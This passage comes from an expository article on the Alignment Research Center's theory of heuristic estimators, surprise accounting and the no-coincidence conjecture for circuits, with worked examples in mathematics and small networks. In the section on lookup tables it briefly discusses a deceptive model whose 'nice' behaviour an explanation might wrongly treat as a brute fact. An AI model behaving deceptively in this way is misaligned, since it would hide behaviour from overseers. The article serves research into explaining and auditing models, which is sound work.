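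G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

G's estimate of the correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of any other quantity X should be zero, provided the estimate of X uses only arguments already in Π. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve the estimate of Y. The restriction to arguments in Π is necessary. Let X be the first digit, and suppose that the outer G uses π₁₀₁ but the inner estimates use no arguments. Then the outer G estimates the error at 90.5 − 90 = 0.5 and multiplies it by 4.5, the inner estimate of X, which gives 2.25 instead of zero. This result is not a fault in the estimator, because the outer G uses more information than the inner estimates do.

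There are two problems with these conditions:

- A program could satisfy iterated estimation by cheating. Whenever it had to estimate G(Y | Π) from a smaller set Π′, it could recognise the pattern, compute G(Y | Π′) and return that. The condition is only useful if it follows from the way G behaves in general. Nobody knows whether also requiring linearity and respect for proofs would rule out this trick.
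- The conditions say nothing about simple inputs. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the code of G, so they give little help to someone trying to find that code.

### Testing errors against a distribution

To avoid self-reference, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues replaced the outer G with an ordinary average. They choose a distribution of expressions Y and a predictor X, which is a quantity that is easy to compute from Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if, on average over the distribution,

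E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0.

An estimator f is X-accurate if E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0. When X = 1, this means that f is right on average. When X is f(Y) itself, it means that the error is uncorrelated with the estimate, which is called self-accuracy. An estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to it can't reduce its average squared error, because the best coefficient for X is E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] / E[X²].

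For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b is right on average, and its error, 2a, is uncorrelated with the estimate. But it is not a-accurate, since E[2a × a] = 2. The formula adds 2a, which makes the estimate exact.

Linear regression finds the combination of predictors with the smallest average squared error, so its result is accurate with respect to all of them. This suggests merging arguments by computing the estimate that each one supports and combining the estimates by regression. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried this on two problems.

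In one problem, the quantity is the average product of n normal variables with mean 0 and known covariances. It equals a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each way contributes the product of the covariances of its pairs. For four variables the average is

Cov(Z₁,Z₂)Cov(Z₃,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₃)Cov(Z₂,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₄)Cov(Z₂,Z₃).

For twenty variables there are about 655 million such terms. An argument computes the sum of some of them, and clever grouping can cover a huge number of terms with little computation. If two arguments each cover s terms and share m of them, adding their results counts the shared terms twice. If the covariances are drawn at random, regression corrects for this by multiplying each result by s/(s + m), which is 1 if the arguments share nothing and 1/2 if they are the same.

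The merge therefore depends on m, and computing m exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof encodes a logical formula in the two arguments. The terms of one argument correspond to the ways of setting each variable to true or false, and the terms of the other correspond to the ways of satisfying each clause. The shared terms then correspond to the settings that make the whole formula true, so computing m means counting those settings.

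This result rules out an efficient linear merge, assuming that #P-hard problems have no efficient solution. It doesn't rule out a more complicated merge, though Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conjecture that none exists. One can merge approximately by sampling terms from one argument and checking how many belong to the other. But the computation required can grow exponentially when the arguments are nearly identical, and it is not known whether this can be avoided.

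The other problem is to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and every column gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Different presumptions of independence give three simple estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Here the regression is easy to compute, but it can return a negative estimate for a table with no negative entries. For a 3 × 3 table containing a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0, the grand-total estimate is positive, and regression subtracts a multiple of it.

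For tables without negative entries, a natural merge avoids this by multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the grand-total estimate. The estimate that combined outgoing and incoming roads in the round-trip problem has the same form. But as far as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues know, this merge isn't right on average over any natural distribution of tables. Requiring accuracy would therefore rule out a sensible estimator and favour an unnatural one.

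They also object that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, whereas an estimate should depend only on the arguments. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the self-referential conditions. They still think a good estimator should meet some version of the principle, but they have no version they consider satisfactory. By the time the paper appeared, the Alignment Research Center had mostly turned to activation modelling, which means learning a statistical description of a network's internal values and using it to answer questions about the network.

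### Selected arguments

An estimator that met all of these conditions could still mislead if someone with a stake in the answer chose its arguments. Someone who wanted a high answer could reveal only the five largest of the twenty digits, which are 9, 9, 8, 8 and 6. Every revealed digit would be correct, but the estimate would rise from 90 to 40 + 15 × 4.5 = 107.5, further from the true sum of 78.

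The problem gets worse as sums get longer. For a million random digits, the default estimate would typically be wrong by about 3,000, but revealing only the digits above 4.5 would raise the estimate by about 1.25 million.

One reply is to let an opponent argue for the other side. If the opponent reveals the five smallest digits, which are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the estimate falls to 86. The two sides eventually reveal every term of a finite sum, but taking turns may not be enough when the sum is infinite. In a counterexample from Christiano and colleagues (2022), a third of the numerators are +2 and the rest are −1. If the denominators are x^(2/3), the k-th +2 appears near x = 3k and adds about 0.96/k^(2/3), while the k-th −1 appears near x = 1.5k and subtracts about 0.76/k^(2/3). Each round raises the total by about 0.2/k^(2/3), and these gains add up to infinity.

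Another reply is to hope that the estimate settles down once G has seen enough good arguments. Proved bounds on the answer don't guarantee this. One counterexample is the sum of ±1/x^(2/3), with signs that follow no pattern and the total cut off at −1 and 1. Someone can always show G enough negative terms to bring the known total below −100. The unknown terms have a total variance of only about 3.6, so they are very unlikely to make up the difference, and G should estimate almost −1. Someone else can then show G enough positive terms to bring the total above 100 and the estimate to almost 1, and this can go on forever. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some condition similar to absolute convergence (a sum that stays finite when every term is made positive) would exclude such cases, but don't know how to define it.

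The remaining reply is to account for how the arguments were chosen. Suppose we know that someone revealed the five largest digits, and the smallest of these is 6. Then none of the other fifteen can be more than 6, so they average about 3 instead of 4.5, and the estimate falls from 107.5 to about 85. But if the person had looked at only half the digits, some of the unrevealed ones could be larger than 6. Christiano and colleagues say that robust estimates from untrusted arguments would require reasonable beliefs about how the arguments were selected. They have not worked out how to form such beliefs, and a heuristic estimator as they define it can't use such beliefs because it receives only the arguments.

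Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) leave open whether G should detect that arguments have been selected, or accept them as given while a separate measure of quality rates them as poor. For that measure they suggest surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for each computation it presents. Selected arguments could still mislead G, but the measure would help in searching for better ones.

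## Surprise accounting: measuring an explanation in bits

Surprise accounting scores an explanation in bits, and a lower score means a better explanation. Jacob Hilton introduced it in June 2024, in the post that the Alignment Research Center published with the Max-of-K proofs. In information theory, an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten heads in a row carry 10 bits, and an event that was certain to happen carries none. The score is a sum:

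total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts how many times the explanation worked out for no apparent reason or, equivalently, how many free parameters it has. Pointing out that two gates in a circuit are of the same kind adds 1 bit if they would match by chance half the time. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the phenomenon still is if we accept the explanation.

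These two amounts correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs certified less accuracy, and it isn't clear which of their proofs explains the model best, because length is measured in operations and accuracy in percentage points. The two amounts in surprise accounting are both in bits, so they can be added.

In the earlier example, the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 add up to 78, against a default estimate of 90. If the digits are random, the sum has about a 2% chance of being exactly 78, so with no explanation the total surprise is about 5.6 bits. Computing all twenty digits leaves no surprise in the sum, but each digit could have been any of ten, so each adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and the total is 66. Revealing only the five largest digits takes about 17 bits. The other fifteen must then add up to 38, when we would expect 67.5,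 which adds another 10 bits of surprise and brings the total for this misleading argument to 27. Giving no explanation has the lowest total, which seems right because 78 is an unremarkable sum.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's main example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. In its top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two. The bottom half has the same shape and reads the same inputs, and a final gate joins the two halves. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any wire into a gate may carry a NOT. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on every input.

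With no explanation, each output is as likely to be TRUE as FALSE. There are 2⁸ = 256 inputs, so the chance that all the outputs are TRUE is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the total surprise is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs. A brute-force proof would have to check the same 256 cases.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each TRUE now adds log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

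The NOTs also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire carries a NOT. In the other seven, either both wires do or neither does. The two wires in each pair could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise to the 1 bit for the final OR.

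To see what we gain from these 16 bits, we define the correlation of two wires as the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. The two wires in an input pair always disagree, so their correlation is −1. If one of the two matching gates they feed is an AND and the other an OR, the gates' outputs also always disagree. If the gates are of the same kind, their outputs disagree on half the inputs, so the correlation is 0. We have not yet noted any pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so by default both cases are equally likely, and the correlation is the average, −1/2.

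The correlation halves again at each later layer. Write TRUE as 1 and FALSE as −1. A gate with inputs X and Y outputs

(X + Y + s(1 − XY)) / 2,

where s is 1 for an OR and −1 for an AND. Multiply this by the output of the matching gate, whose inputs are X′ and Y′, and take the average. The terms with s vanish, because each gate is as likely to be an OR as an AND, independently of the other. The averages of XY′ and YX′ vanish too, because those wires depend on different inputs. This leaves the average of (XX′ + YY′)/4, which is half the correlation of the incoming wires.

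The wires into the final gate therefore have a correlation of −1/8. They agree in 7/16 of cases, and in half of those both are FALSE, so the final OR is FALSE with probability 7/32 and TRUE with probability 25/32. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(32/25) ≈ 107.17 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit better than before.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) equals (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half now computes the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

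| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR, NOTs, and the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third explanation is barely better than the second, but the fourth depends on it. A program that searched for explanations by adding one pattern at a time, and required a clear gain from each, could easily stop at 107 bits.

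We can verify the phenomenon in this circuit by trying all 256 inputs, but that is impossible for a large network. Hilton suggests starting from a claim that sampling supports, such as "the model misbehaves less than once in a million inputs", then finding the best explanation of that claim and working out how often the model misbehaves if the explanation is right. In the circuit, suppose we know only that at least 99% of the outputs are TRUE. The explanation that uses only the final OR then scores about 95 bits. The explanation that uses the pattern of all the gates still scores 23 bits, and it implies that the other 1% of outputs are TRUE as well.

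### When an explanation is complete

An explanation with a low total surprise may still not be the best one. To judge whether a better one is likely to exist, Hilton compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon. Someone who draws 1,000 random circuits and keeps the best has applied about 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. The search therefore accounts for a coincidence of 10 bits in the chosen circuit. If the best known explanation still had 40 bits of surprise, the search could not account for the other 30, and there would probably be more structure to find. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

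*AlgZoo*, a later ARC post that presents a collection of tiny trained networks, uses this to define "full understanding". An estimate of a model's performance qualifies if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

Hilton built the circuit himself, so the explanation's score can be checked against its construction. He chose the top half at random, picking AND or OR for each of the 7 gates and NOT or no NOT for each of their 14 input wires. He then copied the top half, negated the copy by De Morgan's laws, and joined the halves with an OR. The copying fixed 7 gates and 14 wires in the bottom half. Using an OR to join the halves fixed one more choice, and matching its two input wires fixed another. These choices total 23 bits, the same as the score of the last explanation. Hilton concludes that there is no further structure to exploit,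 unless his construction was accidentally redundant.

It was in fact redundant, and a cheaper explanation exists. De Morgan's laws let us push every NOT back to the inputs, swapping ANDs and ORs along the way, without changing what the circuit computes. After that, the circuit always outputs TRUE if

- the final gate is an OR, which costs 1 bit;
- each of the eight inputs carries a NOT in exactly one of the two halves, which costs 8 bits;
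- each of the seven pairs of matching gates includes at least one OR.

When the gates in every pair are opposite, the bottom half is the negation of the top half, as before. Changing an AND to an OR can only make the output TRUE on more inputs, so a pair of two ORs works as well. A random pair has a 3/4 chance of including at least one OR, so this condition adds log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise per pair, or 2.9 bits in all. The total is about 12 bits.

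Hilton used 23 bits to select a circuit whose halves are exact opposites, but at most 12 were needed to select one that always outputs TRUE. The amount of optimization therefore depends on whether we count the bits used or only the bits needed. The 12-bit explanation passes the test if we count the bits used. If we count only the bits needed, it is unclear whether the explanation passes, because other circuits may also always output TRUE, and then fewer than 12 bits would have been enough.

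### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC analyses in the post reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller. It is a recurrent network with two hidden neurons and ten weights, so it reads one number at a time and updates the hidden neurons at each step. It makes about one mistake in 13,000 when the inputs are normally distributed.

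The idea is easiest to see in a version ARC built by hand, which is always correct. After the first number, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is the first neuron's value minus the second's, or x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁. Position 0 therefore scores higher exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

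The weights of the trained network have the same signs, but their sizes are slightly off. To explain its accuracy, ARC looks at Δ, the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. The network has no biases, so the plane of pairs (x₀, x₁) divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ positive.

Four of the six wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal x₀ = x₁, and in each of these the larger coefficient guarantees the right answer. The other two wedges straddle the diagonal, so the network is exactly right there only if a₀ = a₁. These coefficients differ by about one part in 2¹¹, which tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the diagonal by about 2⁻¹² radians in each wedge. The two slivers between the boundary and the diagonal together make up about 2⁻¹¹/(2π) of the plane, or one part in 13,000, which is very close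 to the error rate that ARC measured.

The surprise of this explanation is the sum of what each step costs:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons so that the input weights are +1 or −1 | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four one-sided wedges | 4 |
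| Check that the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two wedges | 22 |

The rescaling and the deduction add no bits because they work for any network that has passed the checks so far. The total is about 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, because the calculation is nearly exact.

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the bits of optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the straddling wedges nearly equal, but nobody counted the bits that training supplied. The only firm upper limit is the number of bits the weights take up, which is 320 if each weight takes 32. ARC is fairly confident that it fully understands this network and less sure about one with 32 weights, and it has not managed to understand one with 432.

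### Lookup tables, hash functions and long lists

Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is sometimes the best explanation available, even though many people would not accept one as an explanation of anything. Suppose that a network has learned yes-or-no labels for n inputs. A table of the labels takes n bits and leaves no surprise. If coin flips decided the labels, we can't expect to do better, and training had to supply about n bits to fit them, so the table is a complete explanation. But if the label is "yes" exactly when the input is even, a rule a few bits long replaces the whole table. The Alignment Research Center likewise concludes that an explanation that uses how the network generalizes may score better than a table, but that if none does, the table is good enough.

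*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) makes a similar argument about generalization. A network that has extracted fewer than n bits from its training data can't have memorized n binary labels, so it must have captured some structure in them. In that case, a lookup table would have a total surprise greater than the number of bits of optimization, so by this test we should keep looking for a better explanation.

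Language models memorize facts whose causes lie outside the model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, an essay by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Barack" with "Obama". An explanation of the network could not cover the history that made this phrase common, so it would have to treat the phrase as a brute fact. The researcher worries that "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" could also be treated as a brute fact, even though a deceptive model would fit that description too. The researcher doubts that anyone can define a measure of quality that correctly separates facts that need explaining from facts that can be treated as brute.

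Surprise accounting would not need a line between facts an explanation may assume and facts it may not, because it counts the bits needed to state each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes about 16 bits, and the entry saves more than that after a few occurrences in the text. In a 2026 reply under the essay, ARC makes a similar point. The fact that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so assuming it would take many bits. If simpler facts about the training data, together with the network's own computations, imply the same behaviour, they make a better explanation. ARC also accepts that if the data are pairs (x, f(x)) for a randomly chosen function f, no explanation is shorter than the pairs themselves.

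Finding a low score may also take too much work. The essay gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. Deriving both from gravity would improve the explanation, so a search for the best score could use up its effort rediscovering Newton's laws, which the model never used. According to the reply, ARC no longer plans to divide its effort between phenomena this way. It now wants a single explanation, about as long as the network's list of weights, that helps answer typical questions about the network. A question selected using n bits may need n more bits of explanation. This fits with counting optimization, because someone who searches through 2ⁿ questions should expect to find a coincidence of about n bits by luck.

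The Alignment Research Center expects that no explanation of a cryptographic hash function's output will beat treating it as random. Suppose that a circuit computes the first bit of a hash and outputs TRUE on 131 of its 256 inputs. Coin flips would give exactly this count about 4.6% of the time, which is 4.4 bits of surprise. Even the most likely count, 128, carries 4.3 bits, so there is almost nothing to explain. Now suppose that someone tries about a million messages until the hash of one starts with 20 zero bits. This is a 20-bit coincidence, but finding it took about 20 bits of optimization, so the search accounts for it and no explanation of how the hash function works is needed.

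Listing every case can fully explain a small network, but the list can be far too long for a deep one. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network is close to such a list, because it checks the wedges one by one. The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. If it doubled at every layer, a twenty-layer network would have about a million pieces, and checking them at one bit each would take at least a million bits. If each layer had ten 32-bit weights, the weights would take up only 6,400 bits. The weights limit the bits of optimization, so ARC would not count such a list as full understanding. A good explanation of a deep network has to use the fact that the same few weights produce all the pieces.

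### Description length and model selection

Adding the cost of a hypothesis to the cost of what it leaves unexplained is an old idea in statistics. The minimum description length principle (MDL) says that the best model of some data is the one that compresses the data most, counting the cost of describing the model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe the simplest version, a two-part code. The sender first transmits a probability distribution p, and then the data in a code that gives each item x a length of log₂(1/p(x)). The message length is

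length of the description of p + sum over the data of log₂(1/p(x)).

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has the same form. A model with k parameters, fitted to n data points, scores

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L) bits,

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. With 1,000 data points, each parameter costs about 5 bits. Hilton describes total surprise as very similar to BIC.

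Replying to a reader, Hilton said that surprise accounting and MDL share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. MDL and BIC select a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting scores explanations of an existing model. In the circuit example, the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. MDL would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE, or x₁ OR (NOT x₁) if the circuit has to use the three kinds of gates. This circuit describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why Hilton's much larger circuit also always outputs TRUE.

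The comparison with BIC also shows why the number of parameters is a poor measure of the information in a trained network. Bernstein and Yue consider a network with N possible weight settings, of which K fit the training data. Specifying one particular setting takes log₂ N bits, but finding any setting that fits takes only log₂(N/K) bits, which is the surprise of a randomly drawn setting fitting the data. They define this surprise as the information content of the solutions. Counting parameters ignores K, so it overestimates the information whenever many settings fit.

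The theory behind (k/2) log₂ n assumes that different parameter settings always give different models, which isn't true of neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version without this assumption, in which describing the model takes λ log₂ n bits, up to smaller terms. Here λ measures how fast the volume of nearly equivalent settings shrinks as we demand a closer match. Roughly, each halving of the permitted error adds λ bits. In the classical case λ is k/2, but it can be much smaller when many settings are equivalent.

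They estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at various stages of training, then measured how much each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a larger estimated λ were generally less compressible. When the models were compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ for a large transformer, so this is mainly evidence that the λ estimates and the compression tests measure related things.

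### What is still informal

Every number in surprise accounting depends on a prior over the alternatives, which Hilton calls a reference class. In the circuit example, the reference class is circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and each wire carries a NOT half the time. Hilton calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, noticing an OR would take 4 bits instead of 1. Specifying which of the circuit's fifteen gates the explanation is about could take another 4 bits. Hilton would like to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or use subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact prior. ARC has no formal account of how to do this.

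There is also no precise rule for which checks add surprise. Hilton's principle is to avoid counting the same fact twice. If an explanation already covers a subcircuit's output, checking that output in a particular case adds no surprise.

By this principle, ARC's count for the ten-parameter network is a few bits too high. In the wedge where x₀ is positive and x₁ is large, for example, a₀ equals a₁ times the size of one recurrent weight. The first 14 checks already establish that this weight is less than 1 in size, so a₀ must be smaller than a₁. The same reasoning covers the other three one-sided wedges, so the 4 bits for comparing coefficients should not be counted. Swapping the two hidden neurons leaves the network unchanged, so two sign patterns would have worked, which removes one more bit. The corrected total is about 35 bits.

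An estimator can also do work that should count as part of the explanation. Suppose the estimator has a built-in routine that runs the circuit on all 256 inputs. An explanation could switch the routine on with a single bit and leave no surprise, for a total of 1 bit. To rule this out, we would have to count the estimator's computation as well, and it isn't clear how many bits to assign to it.

The circuit's 256 bits came from counting its inputs, which doesn't work for a network with real-valued inputs because it has infinitely many. If we instead take the phenomenon to be N correct answers on N sampled inputs, the surprise grows with N, and the method doesn't determine how large N should be. We also need a distribution around the best guess to calculate how surprising the true value is, but a heuristic estimator that returns one number gives only the guess.

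The bits of optimization are the hardest quantity to determine for a trained network. One natural candidate is the surprise of drawing a network at random and getting one that behaves like the trained one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate this by starting at the trained weights and moving in random directions until the network's behaviour changes by more than a small threshold. They use the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which networks behave alike, weighted by the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

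For a version of Pythia with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose put the probability at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 billion bits. By ARC's reasoning, the bits of optimization can't exceed the size of the weights, which is only about 1 billion bits (31 million weights at 32 bits each), so the estimate must be too high a count of them. One likely reason is that the method tends to underestimate the volume. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions can contain almost all of the volume, and random directions miss them. They reduce the error by favouring directions in which behaviour changes slowly, but say it is unclear how close they get to the truth.

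The estimates do move in the expected direction. The volume shrinks as the language model trains, so the number of bits rises. An image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained to do badly on some held-out images had a smaller volume than a normal one. But their method counts only networks that behave the same as the trained one, whereas training selects for low loss, which networks with quite different behaviour may also achieve. Including those would give fewer bits. The same ambiguity arises in Hilton's circuit, where selecting the exact design took 23 bits and getting the output took at most 12.

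ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but in practice it mostly judges estimates by their squared error for a given amount of compute, which is easier to work with.

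## The no-coincidence principle and its formal versions

Surprise accounting can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that a better one exists. ARC expects one mainly because of the no-coincidence principle, Timothy Gowers's claim that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC turned this into a formal conjecture about circuits in 2023 and published it in February 2025.

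### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians are confident that π is a normal number, meaning roughly that its digits are all equally common, but they have no proof. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that such confidence depends mostly on whether a reason for the statement is likely to exist. Under what he calls a "no-miracle" principle, a surprising statement won't be true unless it is true for a reason. There is no sign of a reason for π to favour one digit, let alone a reason whose effect doesn't show up in the first million digits, so π is probably normal.

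Suppose instead that the digit 3 had made up 11% of the first million digits. Random digits would do this with probability below 10⁻²³⁰. Someone reasoning by induction would expect the excess of 3s to continue. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might show, once found, that the excess continues or that it stops. If the excess continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be right and the principle would be false.

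The reason for a pattern can be weaker than a proof. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and we would expect the two kinds to be equally common. But the primes with remainder 3 have a small, persistent lead, known as Chebyshev's bias. Up to 10,000 they lead by 619 to 609. Heuristically, the two kinds should balance when we also count the squares of primes, each as half a prime. The square of an odd number always has remainder 1, so the squares add only to the remainder-1 count, and there should be more primes with remainder 3 to make up the difference. There are 24 odd primes below 100, so their squares add 12 to the count up to 10,000, which is close to the actual gap of 10. Mathematicians can prove that the bias persists, but only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes.

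*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) recounts that Gowers also discusses Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. If we presume independence, an even number of about that size should be the sum of two primes in more than 10¹⁵ ways, while a counterexample would have none. Gowers concludes that it would be an outrageous coincidence if the conjecture were false.

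The principle can't apply to every unlikely statement. For example, someone could copy a million digits of π and state that they appear in π at that position. Random digits would match with probability 10^(−1,000,000), but the match needs no explanation because the digits were copied from π. Gowers therefore restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements and sets out criteria for naturalness. ARC uses a count of bits in place of naturalness.

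### Versions that did not work

In each of ARC's formal versions, a checker program V reads an object and an advice string π (not the number). If the object has some outrageous property, there must be a short π that makes V accept. For nearly all random objects, V must reject every π. The advice string represents the reason for the property.

ARC first considered graphs on three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. A typical graph has around n^1.5 triangles, give or take n^0.75. ARC counted it as an outrageous coincidence if a graph had more than n^(1.75+ε) triangles for some fixed ε > 0. We wouldn't expect even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many by chance. Here V must run in time proportional to the number of edges, because a slower checker could count the triangles.

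This version turned out to be true, though Hilton calls the reason relatively uninteresting. If a graph has that many triangles, either it is lopsided in a way that V can detect directly, or one of the three tables that record its edges contains a stronger pattern than random tables do. In the second case, the advice can be the pattern. Similar results hold for polygons with more sides and for permanents. ARC decided that these settings weren't rich enough and turned to Boolean circuits.

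Circuits can express a great deal of mathematics. For example, suppose a circuit takes five numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture states that for every k greater than 1, there are p and q for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b greater than 1.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post by Neyman, describes two versions for Boolean circuits that ARC rejected. In one, the circuit turns n bits into a single bit, and the coincidence is that it outputs 1 on every input, like Hilton's eight-input circuit. Two problems defeated it:

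- Random circuits don't behave like random functions. If some layer gives the same values on two inputs, every later layer does too, so a deep circuit can lose the difference between inputs but never recover it. Most circuits in some natural random families ignore their input altogether. Always outputting 1 is then no surprise, and if many random circuits do so, a checker can't accept all of them and still reject 99% of random circuits.
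- Sampling works too well. Suppose we avoided the collapse and random circuits did behave like random functions. V could then run the circuit on seven inputs and accept if every output were 1. It would accept every circuit with the property, but only 1 in 128 random circuits, which is less than 1%. V would need no advice and would learn nothing about how the circuit works.

In the other rejected version, the circuit turns 2n bits into n bits, and the coincidence is that it never outputs all zeros. A random function has 2²ⁿ inputs, each giving all zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ inputs should give all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, since V would need to try around 2ⁿ inputs to find one of them. But random circuits still collapse. A circuit that gives the same output on every input almost always avoids all zeros, because its one output is unlikely to be all zeros.

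### The conjecture for reversible circuits

ARC avoided the collapse by using reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit is a bijection, so different inputs always give different outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips the third of its three bits if the other two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. A circuit made of such gates permutes the possible strings without merging any. Theorists conjecture that a random reversible circuit on n wires, with depth about n times some logarithmic factors, is hard to distinguish from a random permutation.

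The Alignment Research Center states the conjecture as follows. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input x ending in n zeros gives an output C(x) that also ends in n zeros. Then there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

- for every C with the property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with V(C, π) = 1;
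- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The circuit has 3n wires so that it matches the version that turned 2n bits into n bits. Setting the last n input bits to zero leaves 2n free, and only the last n output bits matter. With 2n wires, only 2ⁿ inputs would end in n zeros, and each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none did would be about 1/e, or 37%, so it would not be an outrageous coincidence.

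"Polynomial" means that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. This rules out the brute-force explanation, a table of results for all 2²ⁿ inputs. ARC thinks advice about as long as the circuit, up to logarithmic factors, is probably enough.

V must accept every circuit with the property, but it may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. Acceptance is therefore evidence for the property, not a proof of it. If V could make no mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Either condition alone is trivial to meet, the first by always accepting and the second by always rejecting.

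The circuit that applies NOT to every wire has the property, because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. More generally, the property holds if one of the wires starts with a 0 that every gate it enters passes on, possibly flipped, and that ends up as a 1 among the last n outputs. The advice can list where this value is after each layer, and V can check the gates on the route one by one. Almost no random circuit contains such a route, so V would reject nearly all of them. But if V checked only for such routes, it would fail the first condition, because other structures can also produce the property.

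The conjecture depends on how the random circuits are chosen. If every gate were a Toffoli gate, an input of all zeros would always give an output of all zeros, so no circuit would have the property. A V that rejected everything would then make the conjecture trivially true. ARC suggests n² layers of n gates each. In every layer, the 3n wires go to the gates at random, three to a gate, and each gate is a random choice from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits.

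The conjecture is much narrower than the slogan that every striking coincidence has a short explanation. It concerns one property of one kind of circuit, and it implies only that useful advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that V could also satisfy the conjecture with advice that doesn't point to any structure we would recognise as a reason. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

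### How unlikely the property is

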